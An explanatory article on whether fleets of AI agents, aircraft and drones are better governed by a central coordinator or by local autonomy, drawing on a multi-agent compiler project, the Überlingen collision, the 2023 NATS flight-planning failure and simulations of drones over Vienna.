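# Central coordinators versus local autonomy in governing fleets of AI agents

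## The question, the designs and the three measures

When several AI agents share a space or resources, one agent's actions can interfere with another's. Two drones can head for the same patch of air, or two programs can rewrite the same file. To prevent this, designers can broadly either appoint an outside coordinator that tracks every agent and tells it what it may do, or let each agent rely on its own sensors and abilities and on messages from its peers. Air traffic controllers, railway engineers and makers of driverless cars have all faced this choice, and builders of software agents now face it too.

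A fleet from early 2026 shows the problem on a small scale. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, set sixteen copies of the language model Claude to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. No agent managed the others. Each copy claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder, did the work, and sent the result to a shared repository. If two copies claimed the same task, the version-control software git forced the second to pick another. This was enough while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could take a different test. Then the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which is in effect one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others'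 changes, so running sixteen agents brought no gain.

Each repair was sensible by itself, and no agent could have foreseen the trouble from its own copy of the code. Carlini solved the problem without putting anyone in charge. He had GCC, an established compiler, build most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and had the agents' compiler build only the rest. Each agent then met different bugs in different files, so their work no longer overlapped and the collisions stopped. Some pairs of files still failed together even though each file compiled correctly by itself, and Carlini needed another technique to find those pairs.

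*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an AI system that "interacts with an environment through observation and actions", often in pursuit of a goal. This covers both driverless cars and programs that write code. A fleet is a number of agents that act in the same space or on the same resources. An agent's state is whatever one must know to predict its next actions. For a vehicle, this is its position, speed and intended route; for a coding agent, it is its task and the files it is about to change. Carlini's text files recorded state only partially, since two tasks with different names can lead to the same lines of code. A coordinator is a party outside the agents that tracks their state and grants, orders or refuses their actions.

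### Four designs

The simplest design has no coordination at all. Each agent acts on what it senses and treats the others as part of its environment. This works when the agents' tasks barely overlap, but it can fail badly when they overlap more. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three agents that didn't know of one another were told to rewrite the same program in three different languages, and they were soon killing each other's processes.

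In a peer-to-peer design, the agents exchange messages or leave marks in a shared record, and no one has authority over them. Such agents have local autonomy because each decides from its own sensing and from what its peers report. Carlini's fleet is of this kind, although git provides a small element of central control by rejecting a second claim. A shared record can become a bottleneck, as Wilson Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. At Cursor, a company that makes coding software, a fleet of equals claimed tasks through one shared file with a lock on it. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them slowed to the output of two or three. Lin's team then dropped the lock and let a write fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents now kept to small, safe changes and none took on the hard problems.

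In a central design, a coordinator receives the state of every agent, and no agent acts without the coordinator's order or permission. For instance, a manager at a junction for driverless cars can require each car to hold a reservation before it enters. In a team of language-model agents, the coordinator is an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task, assigns the pieces and checks the results.

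In a hybrid design, a coordinator plans ahead and the agents themselves handle what the plan missed. Cursor's team ended up with something close to this. Planner agents explored the code and created tasks, worker agents completed them without consulting one another, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether to continue. This let hundreds of workers run at once on a single project. The planners are also language models, but they are separate from the workers whose tasks they set. Workers resolved conflicts between their changes themselves. Lin reports that the team had also built an integrator role to resolve conflicts and control quality, but that it caused more bottlenecks than it removed.

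Each of these fleets had one owner, who could change the design at will. Reid and colleagues analyze only fleets with a single owner, and still warn that a collection of agents can be unsafe even when each agent is safe. When the agents belong to different owners, it is unclear who could appoint a coordinator or why anyone would obey it.

### Seeing, advising and commanding

The word "coordinator" conflates three powers: seeing, advising and commanding. A coordinator sees when it collects the agents' state in one place. It advises when it recommends an action that the agent is free to reject. It commands when the agent must comply or needs permission to proceed.

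A system may centralise one of these and not the others. A navigation service collects the positions of drivers' phones and gives advice centrally, but each driver still chooses the road. A traffic light on a fixed timer controls every car at the crossing without detecting any of them. Similarly, Git could reject a claim in Carlini's fleet without any information about what the agents were about to do.

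The distinction matters because the powers carry different risks. Central sight creates a store of information that somebody can leak or misuse. If central sight fails, the agents lose a picture of their surroundings but can keep moving. If central command fails, agents that need permission must stop or act without it. The risks of advice fall between those of sight and command, but where nearly every agent follows it, a bad recommendation does about as much damage as a bad order.

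Public argument about AI agents often overlooks the difference between observing agents and controlling them. *We're flying blind on agents* (Chace, 2026) complains that companies are putting a growing fleet of agents into service with no air traffic control, but the problem it goes on to describe is a lack of visibility. Analyst firms survey the market but never observe the agents. AI laboratories observe the traffic to their own models, but have to infer where one agent ends and the next begins. Cloud operators have exact records of the agents registered on their platforms, but miss any agent that calls a model directly. All three miss an agent that runs on its owner's machines, using a model whose weights anyone can download. An independent body could combine these partial views into one record. That would add real knowledge, but the body would still have no power to halt an agent, so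 it would not amount to air traffic control.

### Throughput, failure and information

Throughput is the number of vehicles or tasks a system completes per unit of time. Comparisons of throughput are fair only at an equal level of safety, since a junction can always pass more cars by letting them travel closer together. Coordination also takes time. If every agent in a fleet of *n* had to consult every other, there would be *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 120 for sixteen agents and 499,500 for a thousand. Most peer-to-peer designs avoid this by having agents communicate only with those nearby. A coordinator needs only one link to each agent, but it has to keep up with messages from all of them.

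The measure of failure is what happens when the coordinator or an agent breaks down. A coordinator on which every agent depends is a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops or endangers the whole system. Suppose 1,000 agents need a coordinator that works 99.9% of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so the coordinator is down for about 8.8 of them, and all 1,000 agents stop together. Now suppose there is no coordinator, and each agent fails independently for 0.1% of the time. On average, one agent is down at any moment. Both fleets lose an average of 8,760 agent-hours a year.

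The consequences differ. With the coordinator, the number of idle agents is zero for nearly the whole year and 1,000 for the rest, with a standard deviation of about 32. Without it, the standard deviation is about 1, and ten or more agents are down together for only three or four seconds in an average year. A delivery company can replace one missing robot from its spares, but no company keeps a thousand spares. However, an operator may prefer a rare stoppage that everybody notices to frequent small faults that somebody must keep finding. The example also makes the central fleet look slightly better than it would be, because its agents would break down individually as well.

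The harm from a stoppage depends on the degraded mode, the reduced way of working that a system falls back on when part of it fails. If the agents can work at half speed without their coordinator, an outage causes half the loss. If the agents are aircraft, they cannot stop in flight, so the first priority for the degraded mode is safety.

The calculation for the second fleet assumes that agents fail independently. A common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many agents at once, breaks that assumption. If only a tenth of each agent's downtime came from a fault that all of them shared, the fleet without a coordinator would stop completely for about 53 minutes a year. Agents built on the same language model are obvious candidates for this kind of failure, which Reid and colleagues list among their main failure modes as "monoculture collapse". Anthropic found that similar agents tend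 to make the same choice at once. When 30 agents started work together on a game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents had no coordinator and no means of coordinating except the limited-capacity job queue they shared. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic's researchers expect agents in ordinary use to vary more than this, since they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on one company's models, though still less than people would.

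Faults can also spread through the space that agents share. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* describes a video from 6 December 2025 in which two driverless Waymo taxis appear to have hit each other on a dead-end street. A third, coming the other way, had stopped, apparently because it sensed them. The three cars kept people from driving out of the street, and a Waymo employee came to the scene. Counting only the broken vehicles would leave out most of this disruption.

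The measure of information is who learns what about whom. In a central design, one party may learn the state of every agent while the agents learn almost nothing about each other. In a peer-to-peer design, no party needs to know the state of every agent, but each agent discloses its plans to whoever is nearby, which may include a competitor or a stranger. What is disclosed matters as much as who receives it. A junction manager needs to know when a car will arrive and which way it will turn, but not the passenger's final address. Withholding information reduces throughput, however, because an agent that does not know where its neighbour is going must leave room for everywhere the neighbour might go.

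### The argument since 1981

Researchers were arguing over these designs decades before language models existed. *Distributed Intelligence for Air Fleet Control* (Steeb, Cammarata and colleagues, 1981), from the American research organisation RAND, set out six ways to divide the control of aircraft among several processors. It developed one in detail, in which each aircraft had its own processor that sensed or inferred the intentions of other aircraft, made plans and communicated with the other processors. A companion paper, *AUTOPILOT* (Thorndyke et al., 1981), described the planning program for each aircraft and four arrangements that differed in how far the aircraft cooperated and communicated.

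Steeb and colleagues hoped for speed, lower cost, reliability, flexibility and less long-distance communication, and advocates of local autonomy can still cite these advantages. An agent's knowledge of its surroundings is more current than any copy sent elsewhere. For example, if a message takes half a second to reach a coordinator and return, a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres in that time. If agents fail separately, most of the fleet keeps working.

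The case for a central coordinator starts from what an agent cannot know. *Distributed Problem Solving for Air Fleet Control*, a follow-up by Steeb, McArthur and colleagues (1984), argued that two agents who know only their own surroundings and intentions have no basis for preventing a conflict between their plans. Even if two aircraft notice that they are on course to collide, it may be critical that only one of them detours, because if both do, they may meet again on the new course. A coordinator with a view of the whole airspace can decide which one detours and check the new route against all the other traffic.

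The RAND team tried to get the same result from peers. In a simulated airspace of 14 by 23 miles, each aircraft could sense only a limited distance and could send at most five messages every 15 seconds. The aircraft in a conflict chose one among them to find a new route while the others kept to theirs. If it failed, it asked another to try. The team compared three rules for choosing that aircraft in eight traffic scenarios.

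| Rule for choosing which aircraft replans | Near misses or collisions per scenario | Messages sent per aircraft | Fuel units used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed convention, applied silently to what each aircraft senses | 4.3 | 10.9 | 96 |
| The aircraft with the most freedom to change course | 1.4 | 28.6 | 108 |
| The aircraft that knows most about the others' plans | 2.3 | 28.2 | 101 |

The silent convention used few messages and did well in light traffic, but it failed when three or four aircraft were in conflict at once. Choosing the aircraft with the most freedom cut dangerous encounters by two thirds but took 2.6 times as many messages. Choosing the best-informed aircraft, in the last row, had a surprising result. That aircraft often found routes that suited the traffic as a whole. When it found none, it had to hand the problem to aircraft that knew little about the rest of the traffic,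 and in crowded conditions the outcome was often catastrophic. The rule had concentrated knowledge in one aircraft, which gave a group of peers the same weakness as a system with a central coordinator.

Steeb and colleagues called these tests rudimentary and assumed that every message arrived without error. They also did not test a central controller on the same scenarios. The figures therefore rank three ways of organising peers, but do not show whether a controller that could see the whole airspace would have reduced dangerous encounters below 1.4 per scenario.

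## Air traffic control: the Überlingen collision and the British failure of 2023

The RAND team asked whether aircraft could keep themselves apart, but airliners in busy airspace fly under a hybrid design. Controllers on the ground direct every flight, and a peer-to-peer system on board steps in for the last half minute if two aircraft still come too close. Two failures show this design's weaknesses. In 2002, after the controller and the onboard system gave opposite orders, two aircraft collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people aboard. In 2023 a British flight-planning system stopped working. Air traffic stayed safe, but the failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers.

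### From flight plan to last resort

Control of a flight begins before take-off, when the airline files a flight plan. The plan lists the aircraft's type, speed and route, which is a series of named points on the map called waypoints. In Europe, the intergovernmental organisation Eurocontrol processes the plan and forwards it to the countries that need it. If more flights are planned through a piece of airspace than its controllers can handle, Eurocontrol delays some of their take-offs. This limits each controller's traffic, but it does not keep any particular pair of aircraft apart.

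Strategic separation removes conflicts from the routes before departure, and tactical separation resolves them during the journey. Air traffic control depends mainly on tactical separation. A controller watches a sector of airspace on radar and gives crews headings, speeds and altitudes by radio. Around Zurich in 2002, controllers normally had to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. A computer on the ground, the short-term conflict alert, warned them about two minutes before two aircraft would come too close.

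The last layer is TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which needs no ground equipment. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), on the Überlingen collision, by the German accident investigation agency BFU, explains how it works. The TCAS computer sends a radio query to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply with the aircraft's altitude. The delay of the reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing. Every second, the computer recalculates the time until the two aircraft are closest. Above 20,000 feet, a conflict less than 48 seconds away triggers a spoken warning, "traffic, traffic", after which the crew should look for the other aircraft but not yet manoeuvre. At 35 seconds, TCAS issues an order, such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". The pilot should respond within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute.

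If both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. If both computers pick the same direction at the same moment, a fixed rule based on the aircraft's identification codes makes one of them switch. The method works only if both crews obey. It addresses, without a central coordinator, the danger that the RAND team described in 1984, in which two aircraft both detour and meet again on their new courses.

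TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, ACAS X, also coordinates opposite moves between aircraft, but its on-board unit looks up orders in a table that a computer calculated in advance. The developers of ACAS X, who included MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), built a statistical model of aircraft movements and sensor errors. They gave every bad outcome a penalty, very high for a collision and low for a needless alarm. The computer then worked backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the order with the lowest expected penalty in each situation.

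### The collision at Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people aboard was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles near Lake Constance, in German airspace managed by the Zurich control centre. When the Tupolev's crew first called Zurich, the aircraft were about 64 nautical miles apart, and the controller did not notice the conflict. BFU calculates that an ordinary order to descend would have kept the required separation if he had given it by 21:33:49 universal time. He gave it one minute later, 43 seconds before the collision.

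| Seconds before collision | Controller in Zurich | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Begins to order the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet | | |
| 36 | Finishes the order | Crew starts down; TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent, and the pilot obeys |
| 29 | Repeats the order, then gives the wrong position for the Boeing | Crew acknowledges and keeps descending | |
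| 22 | | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | Misses the Boeing's report | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 8 | | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
| 0 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their TCAS display for more than a minute. The controller's order to descend because of crossing traffic fitted what they saw, and they acted on it before he had finished speaking. TCAS then instructed them to climb. A copilot with no duties on that flight pointed this out, and the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his order more emphatically, which ended the discussion. He also told the crew that the Boeing was to their right when it was on their left, so the instructor searched the wrong part of the sky. The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the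 controller had not spoken first.

Either TCAS or the controller alone would have prevented the collision. Eurocontrol's simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed each other safely if both crews had followed their TCAS orders accurately. The BFU also concludes that the controller's order, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would not have descended.

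TCAS could reverse its instructions when a crew did the opposite of what it instructed, but to prevent frequent reversals, the software allowed one only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended at almost the same rate and never met this condition. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident. In Eurocontrol's simulation, the modified software produced a reversal that would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed it.

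The controller did not know about the TCAS orders, because no automatic link passed them to the ground. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, so he could not have seen the Boeing's descent until 8 seconds before the collision. The Boeing's pilots had to report their order by radio, and did so only after 23 seconds, partly because the controller and the Tupolev were using the frequency. By then the controller had seen the Tupolev start down, considered the problem solved and turned to a third aircraft on another frequency. That aircraft called at the same time as the Boeing reported, and he did not hear the Boeing. He worked from an outdated picture for the last half minute, and a coordinator can direct agents safely only if it has current information about what they are doing.

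### The control centre that night

The Zurich control centre had several defences against a controller's mistake, and a single maintenance job removed most of them. While technicians adapted the computers to a new division of the airspace, the radar ran in a fallback mode without the visual conflict alert or automatic labels for new targets. The technicians also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup telephone system had a fault. An audible conflict alert still worked and sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it.

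Only one controller was on duty in the room. His colleague was resting in a lounge, a habit on quiet nights that management had known about and tolerated for years. The remaining controller worked at two desks, with two radio frequencies and radar screens set to different scales. He spent much of the last few minutes before the collision trying to telephone the tower at Friedrichshafen, which a delayed Airbus was approaching. Three additional colleagues were there to support the controllers and technicians, but nobody had told him what their tasks were. The written maintenance instructions did not explain which equipment he would lose.

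Controllers in Karlsruhe, a neighbouring German centre, saw the danger when their own conflict alert went off more than two minutes before the collision. They tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. They did not call the aircraft on the emergency frequency, because the rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller first. BFU thinks they were right, since a third voice would probably have added to the confusion and might not have reached either crew. But this meant they could help only through the telephone lines, which technicians had switched off. The technicians' work had disabled Zurich's conflict alert, its telephones and the help from Karlsruhe, which had looked like separate safeguards.

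The second controller's absence removed the remaining check. The controller on duty had let two aircraft come closer than the rules allowed in May 2001, also while working without a second controller. BFU sees the same weakness in both events, that nobody was there to catch an error, and does not take the earlier one as evidence of incompetence. A second check on a human or automated coordinator is useful only if it is available when the error occurs.

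### Two authorities without a settled precedence

In 2002 the international rules did not state clearly whether a crew should obey the controller or TCAS when their orders conflicted. The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, left pilots free to use "their best judgement and full authority" in a traffic conflict. ICAO warned clearly against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a TCAS order, but only in an annex that contained mainly technical specifications. The Tupolev's operations manual ranked the controller's instructions among the most important means of avoiding collisions, yet it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control and, a few lines later, required pilots to follow it. European guidance stated that TCAS should prevail over a conflicting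 instruction, but it was not legally binding on either airline.

This was dangerous even though each authority's orders were sound. Each crew could follow the controller or TCAS, which gives four combinations. If both had followed the controller, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level. If both had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. If only the Tupolev had followed TCAS, it would have climbed while the Boeing stayed level. The fourth combination, which occurred, was the only one that sent both aircraft the same way. The Tupolev followed the controller and the Boeing followed TCAS, so both descended.

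Any rule that both crews shared would therefore have prevented this collision, including a rule always to obey the controller. There are still good reasons to give TCAS priority. It issues an order only after the other methods of separation have failed, when there is no time to consult anyone. Its data are more recent than the radar picture. It also coordinates its orders to the two crews, while a controller can speak to only one crew at a time.

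Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey TCAS orders, regardless of any contrary instruction they receive before, during or after the order. ICAO's procedures now require this unless obeying would endanger the aircraft. The rule is robust because a crew can follow it without knowing what the controller knows. Under the 2002 procedures, controllers were already instructed not to interfere, but only once a pilot had reported a TCAS order, and the Zurich controller never heard the report. BFU also recommended an automatic link to send TCAS orders to the ground, because a crew can obey an order without the controller knowing about it.

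### The British failure of 28 August 2023

In 2023, NATS, the company that runs British en-route air traffic control, lost the automatic supply of flight plans that showed its controllers what traffic was coming. Controllers could still see aircraft and speak to them. The failure involved no conflict between authorities. The UK Civil Aviation Authority commissioned the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), in which a panel set out the causes.

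At 08:32 on a busy public holiday, the British system received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol had converted the plan to a European format and added extra waypoints, as it normally does. The British software had to find the part of the route inside UK airspace. It identified the entry point correctly and then searched for the exit point. It rejected the first two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan. The third candidate was Deauville in France, coded DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software accepted the match, which placed the flight's exit from UK airspace long before its entry.

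Because this was impossible, the main system disconnected itself to avoid passing corrupt data to controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan in the same way and disconnected itself too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. The airline's plan was valid, but this combination had not occurred in the more than 15 million other plans the software had processed. NATS had specified that the system must handle duplicate waypoint names. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, left the relevant logic out of the code, and neither company found the omission in testing.

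The two systems stood in separate rooms and had separate power supplies and data feeds. This separation protects against random faults in a single machine. If two machines are each out of order for one hour in 1,000, and their faults are independent, both will be out of order at once for only one hour in a million. But the two British systems ran identical software on identical hardware, so an input that stopped one was certain to stop the other. A second program, written separately, might have handled the plan differently. NATS uses such diversity for its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar, but told the CAA panel that developing and safety-testing a second program for flight planning would cost too much. Neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of any other air traffic service that used such diversity for flight planning.

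Restarting the system did not help because the message switch that fed it removed a message only after the system had processed it, so the Paris plan stayed at the front of the queue. Each time engineers restored the connection, the switch sent the same plan and the system stopped again. The engineer who could perform a full restart was on call at home and needed an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS did not contact the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, until more than four hours after the failure. The company estimates that it then took no more than 30 minutes to find the solution, which was to move the plan to a different queue.

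It is debatable whether the software should have stopped at all. NATS maintains that stopping and raising an alarm was the safest response, because the program could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty, and skipping messages is risky when a later message may amend an earlier one. The panel accepted the concern for safety but held that the design should have been able to set the faulty plan aside. A system could, for example, quarantine the first such plan for a human to inspect and stop only if others followed. That would have required the attention of one member of staff and perhaps delayed one flight.

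### How NATS cut the flow

Without automatic processing, staff had to type the data in by hand. They could enter about 60 flight plans an hour, while the system handled 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. The controllers' computers held enough processed data for the next four hours, but the data became less accurate as flights changed their routes, speeds or levels. NATS had staff mainly update the data for aircraft already in the air, and it limited further takeoffs to preserve the remaining accuracy.

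| Local time | Permitted flights per hour in UK airspace | State of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | No special limit | Automatic processing stops |
| 11:00 | 360 | Staff update stored plans by hand |
| 12:30 | 60 | Stored plans run out two minutes later |
| 13:00 | 30 | Staff rely on manual entry |
| 14:27 | 30 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 15:24 | Limits begin to ease | Automatic processing |
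| 18:03 | No special limit | Automatic processing |

This degraded mode worked as a safety measure, and NATS received no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from the failure. It worked because most of the traffic was still on the ground. Eurocontrol can delay departures from Europe and neighbouring regions, but it cannot hold back aircraft already crossing the Atlantic. The four-hour store of plans gave NATS time to let that traffic land before capacity reached its lowest point. A coordinator whose agents cannot stop needs such a reserve, because if it lost its information all at once, it would have no safe way to reduce the load.

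The drawback was lost throughput. The CAA estimated that cancellations affected about 300,000 passengers, delays of more than three hours another 95,000, and shorter delays at least 300,000 more. The trade article *CAA to launch independent review of NATS technical issue* (ADS Advance, 2023) reported hundreds of delayed and cancelled flights, but the passenger figures suggest more, since 300,000 passengers would fill 2,000 flights at 150 people per aircraft. The technical fault lasted six hours, but aircraft and crews ended the day in the wrong places, and some passengers did not get home until the end of the week. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, of which airlines bore about £65 million.

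The panel pressed NATS on whether more staff entering data by hand could have kept traffic moving. NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff, working around the clock in the busiest seven months, could provide 80% of the automatic system's capacity for £10.75 million a year. Even if those staff prevented all the damage, they would pay for themselves only if a failure of this size happened at least once every seven to nine years. NATS also expected so much manual entry to produce more errors and an unacceptable safety risk. The panel agreed that a full manual substitute was not justified, but recommended that NATS look for smaller improvements to its contingency plans and match the number of engineers on site to the level of traffic.

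After its system failed in 2023, NATS took 51 minutes to warn its own operations supervisors and more than two hours, until 10:43, to contact Eurocontrol about restrictions. Some airports first heard of the problem from the news. Airlines told the panel that an early warning, even of a fault that engineers might soon fix, would have helped them prepare. NATS feared that such warnings could cause more disruption than they prevented. The airlines' argument is stronger than NATS's where preparation costs little, such as adding staff to help desks, but weaker where a warning leads them to cancel flights. The panel recommended that NATS consider earlier notice and frequent updates.

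### Ninety seconds without radar in 2025

A shorter failure in the United States affected controllers' radar and radio directly. At about 3:55 a.m. on 9 May 2025, controllers in Philadelphia who handle traffic for Newark airport, near New York, lost radar displays and communications for about 90 seconds, according to the FAA, which attributed the failure to a telecommunications outage. The same unit had a similar failure on 28 April.

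Later that month the FAA capped Newark at 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour while a runway was under repair, and at 34 of each outside the construction periods. Staff shortages and the runway work contributed to these limits along with the outage. As in Britain, when the FAA could not rely fully on its central equipment and staff, it gave controllers fewer aircraft. During the 90-second outage, nobody in Philadelphia could have resolved a new conflict by radio. TCAS would still have worked, because it uses no ground equipment, but it is a last resort for preventing collisions and cannot organise a queue for a runway.

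### Free flight

Equipment faults have caused just over 5% of NATS's en-route delay minutes since 2011, according to the CAA panel. That figure understates the effect of failures like the one on 28 August, because delay minutes exclude cancelled flights. Even so, shortages of controllers and limits on the traffic they can handle cause the vast majority of the delays that air traffic services are responsible for. If controllers' workload is the bottleneck, handing their task to flight crews might remove it.

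This is the idea behind free flight, and it resembles Steeb and colleagues' design, which gave each aircraft its own processor. In 1995 a US industry committee proposed letting crews choose their own routes and speeds, with controllers intervening only where necessary. Researchers at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, working with NASA, also made crews responsible for separation from other aircraft. Each aircraft broadcast its position and speed, and an onboard computer looked for conflicts and proposed small changes of course or altitude. Jacco Hoekstra and colleagues at NLR tested this with airline pilots in a flight simulator, at up to three times the traffic density of Western Europe at the time. The pilots found the workload and safety acceptable even in the densest traffic.

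Mid-air collisions are too rare for pilots' ratings to establish their risk, so researchers have to simulate enormous numbers of encounters, including ones in which equipment fails. Using such methods, Henk Blom and Bert Bakker reported in 2015 that an advanced form of self-separation could safely handle en-route traffic well above 2005 levels. The research therefore does not show that cruising aircraft need a central controller. However, its simulations assume that every aircraft follows the same self-separation concept, which is not the case in real airspace.

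Überlingen shows how hard that starting point is to reach. ICAO first set a standard for onboard collision avoidance systems in 1993. By 2002 the United States and Europe required them on large airliners, but Russia did not require them for domestic flights, and the rules for using them still contradicted one another. Free flight would need far more equipment and far more uniform behaviour than TCAS does. The crews could not have relied on sight instead. The Tupolev and the Boeing closed at about 365 metres per second, and BFU found that neither crew could have judged the other aircraft's height and path in the dark soon enough to avoid it.

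A gradual change is also difficult, because controllers must keep separating the aircraft that lack the equipment while working around others that choose their own paths. Near airports, somebody has to decide the order of landing as well as prevent collisions. If aircraft all depended on satellite navigation and each other's broadcasts, one fault could affect them all. These difficulties favour keeping the controllers, even if self-separation is safe in the middle of a flight. Controllers still separate aircraft in busy airspace, and much current research tries to automate their work while keeping it centralised.

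### AI agents as controllers

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes one such project, which involves NATS itself. Its program, Agent Mallard, plans and issues the instructions a controller would give, using explicit rules instead of a trained neural network. Agents that learn by trial and error in simulators have handled large numbers of aircraft, but what they have learned is hard to verify or explain. Some also issue more tiny corrections than a controller could read out or a pilot would want to follow. Other researchers have reduced this problem by bundling the corrections into single instructions.

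A controller who picks headings in steps of 5 degrees has 72 to choose from, along with about 20 flight levels, and the combinations multiply with each additional aircraft. Mallard reduces these choices by using fixed, satellite-guided routes, each with a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side. The left and right lanes stay 7 nautical miles apart, even around bends, so the route design provides part of the separation before any aircraft takes off. The agent has to choose only among lanes, levels and speeds.

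Every few seconds, Mallard takes the positions and plans of all aircraft in its sector and those due to enter within 15 minutes. It drafts the most efficient plan for each and simulates up to an hour of traffic, varying the wind and pilots' response times. If two aircraft come too close in the simulation, it tries a standard remedy from a list based on controllers' expertise, such as moving both to parallel lanes or sending one up and the other down. It then simulates the whole sector again, because a remedy for one pair may create a conflict with a third aircraft. If that happens, it tries to resolve the new conflict or goes back and tries another remedy. It issues instructions only after it has found a plan that keeps all the aircraft apart.

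The simulations also include a 15-minute loss of communication, during which each aircraft follows its last instruction and receives no others. Mallard rejects any plan that would be unsafe in that case. This precaution is useful for any coordinator because it tests every order for an outage in advance. If the simulation was accurate, a failure like the one in Philadelphia would leave the aircraft on paths already tested for a much longer loss of communication.

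Mallard has so far directed only simulated aircraft. British controllers who walked through its decisions found them broadly in line with expert reasoning, and in initial tests it resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios. Kent and colleagues had not yet completed the full evaluation, which will use measures drawn from the legal requirements for assessing human controllers. The lesson of Überlingen would also apply to an automated controller of this kind. Even if it repeated its simulation every few seconds, its information could still be outdated when a crew had just received a TCAS order, so the crew would have to obey TCAS over the agent, just as they now obey it over a human controller.

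## Drones over Vienna: three degrees of central control compared

In 2022, a European research project compared central control with local autonomy, which the RAND team had not done, by simulating thousands of drones over Vienna. *Metropolis II*, by Veytia, Badea and colleagues, describes the three traffic systems it tested. In the first, a central authority planned every flight; in the second, the drones avoided each other by themselves; and the third combined the two methods. The first two were about equally safe, and the third was safer than either. But the systems differed in more than their degree of central control, and later work by some of the same researchers changes part of the result.

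### Three systems for one city

The simulated airspace was a cylinder 8 kilometres in radius and 500 feet (about 150 metres) high. Drones could fly in any direction over the outskirts, except through closed areas such as parks, but had to follow the streets between the buildings in the centre. They cruised at 20 or 30 knots (about 10 or 15 metres per second) and mostly delivered parcels and food. A few were on emergency flights, which their operators announced only shortly before take-off.

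Scenarios ranged from 1,660 to 8,290 drones, all due to depart within an hour. The researchers ran each scenario nine times with newly generated traffic. In some runs they added wind of up to 5 knots, and in others up to 100 rogue aircraft at a time. These followed the streets over the centre but changed altitude at random and never gave way.

Safety was measured by counting conflicts and intrusions. Drones were supposed to stay at least 32 metres apart horizontally or 25 feet vertically. A conflict is a predicted breach of that separation within ten seconds, assuming each drone continues in a straight line. An intrusion is an actual breach. Most intrusions are not collisions, and many conflicts never become intrusions because a drone takes avoiding action or turns at the next corner, which the straight-line prediction doesn't account for.

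In the centralised concept, a single authority set the route, altitude and departure time of every flight before take-off. The drones had to follow these plans as closely as they could. They had no means of avoiding each other in flight, so the concept relied on strategic separation alone.

The hybrid concept also had a central planner. Once a flight had booked a stretch of its route, the planner removed that stretch from the map for a time, and later flights had to go around it or wait. In the air, the drones themselves changed speed or altitude to resolve any conflicts the plan had missed. The designers kept some altitude layers free for these manoeuvres.

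In the decentralised concept, each drone chose its own route and took off without checking it against other drones' routes. It relied on tactical separation, again by changing speed and altitude. A central monitor still measured congestion above the streets and raised the routing penalty for busy ones, but each drone could decide whether to change its route in response.

### Many more conflicts, about as many intrusions

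| Measure | Centralised | Hybrid | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts per flight | Fewest | Slightly more than centralised | About ten times as many in dense traffic |
| Intrusions | About the same as decentralised | Fewest | About the same as centralised, slightly more in the densest traffic |
| Flight time | Close to decentralised | Longest | Close to centralised, but rising with traffic |
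| Average delay | Low | Highest, rising steeply with traffic | Low, rising slightly with traffic |
| Spread of delay across flights | Uneven | Uneven, and worst in dense traffic | Most even |
| Extra intrusions caused by rogue aircraft | About the same as decentralised | Fewest | About the same as centralised, but more variable |

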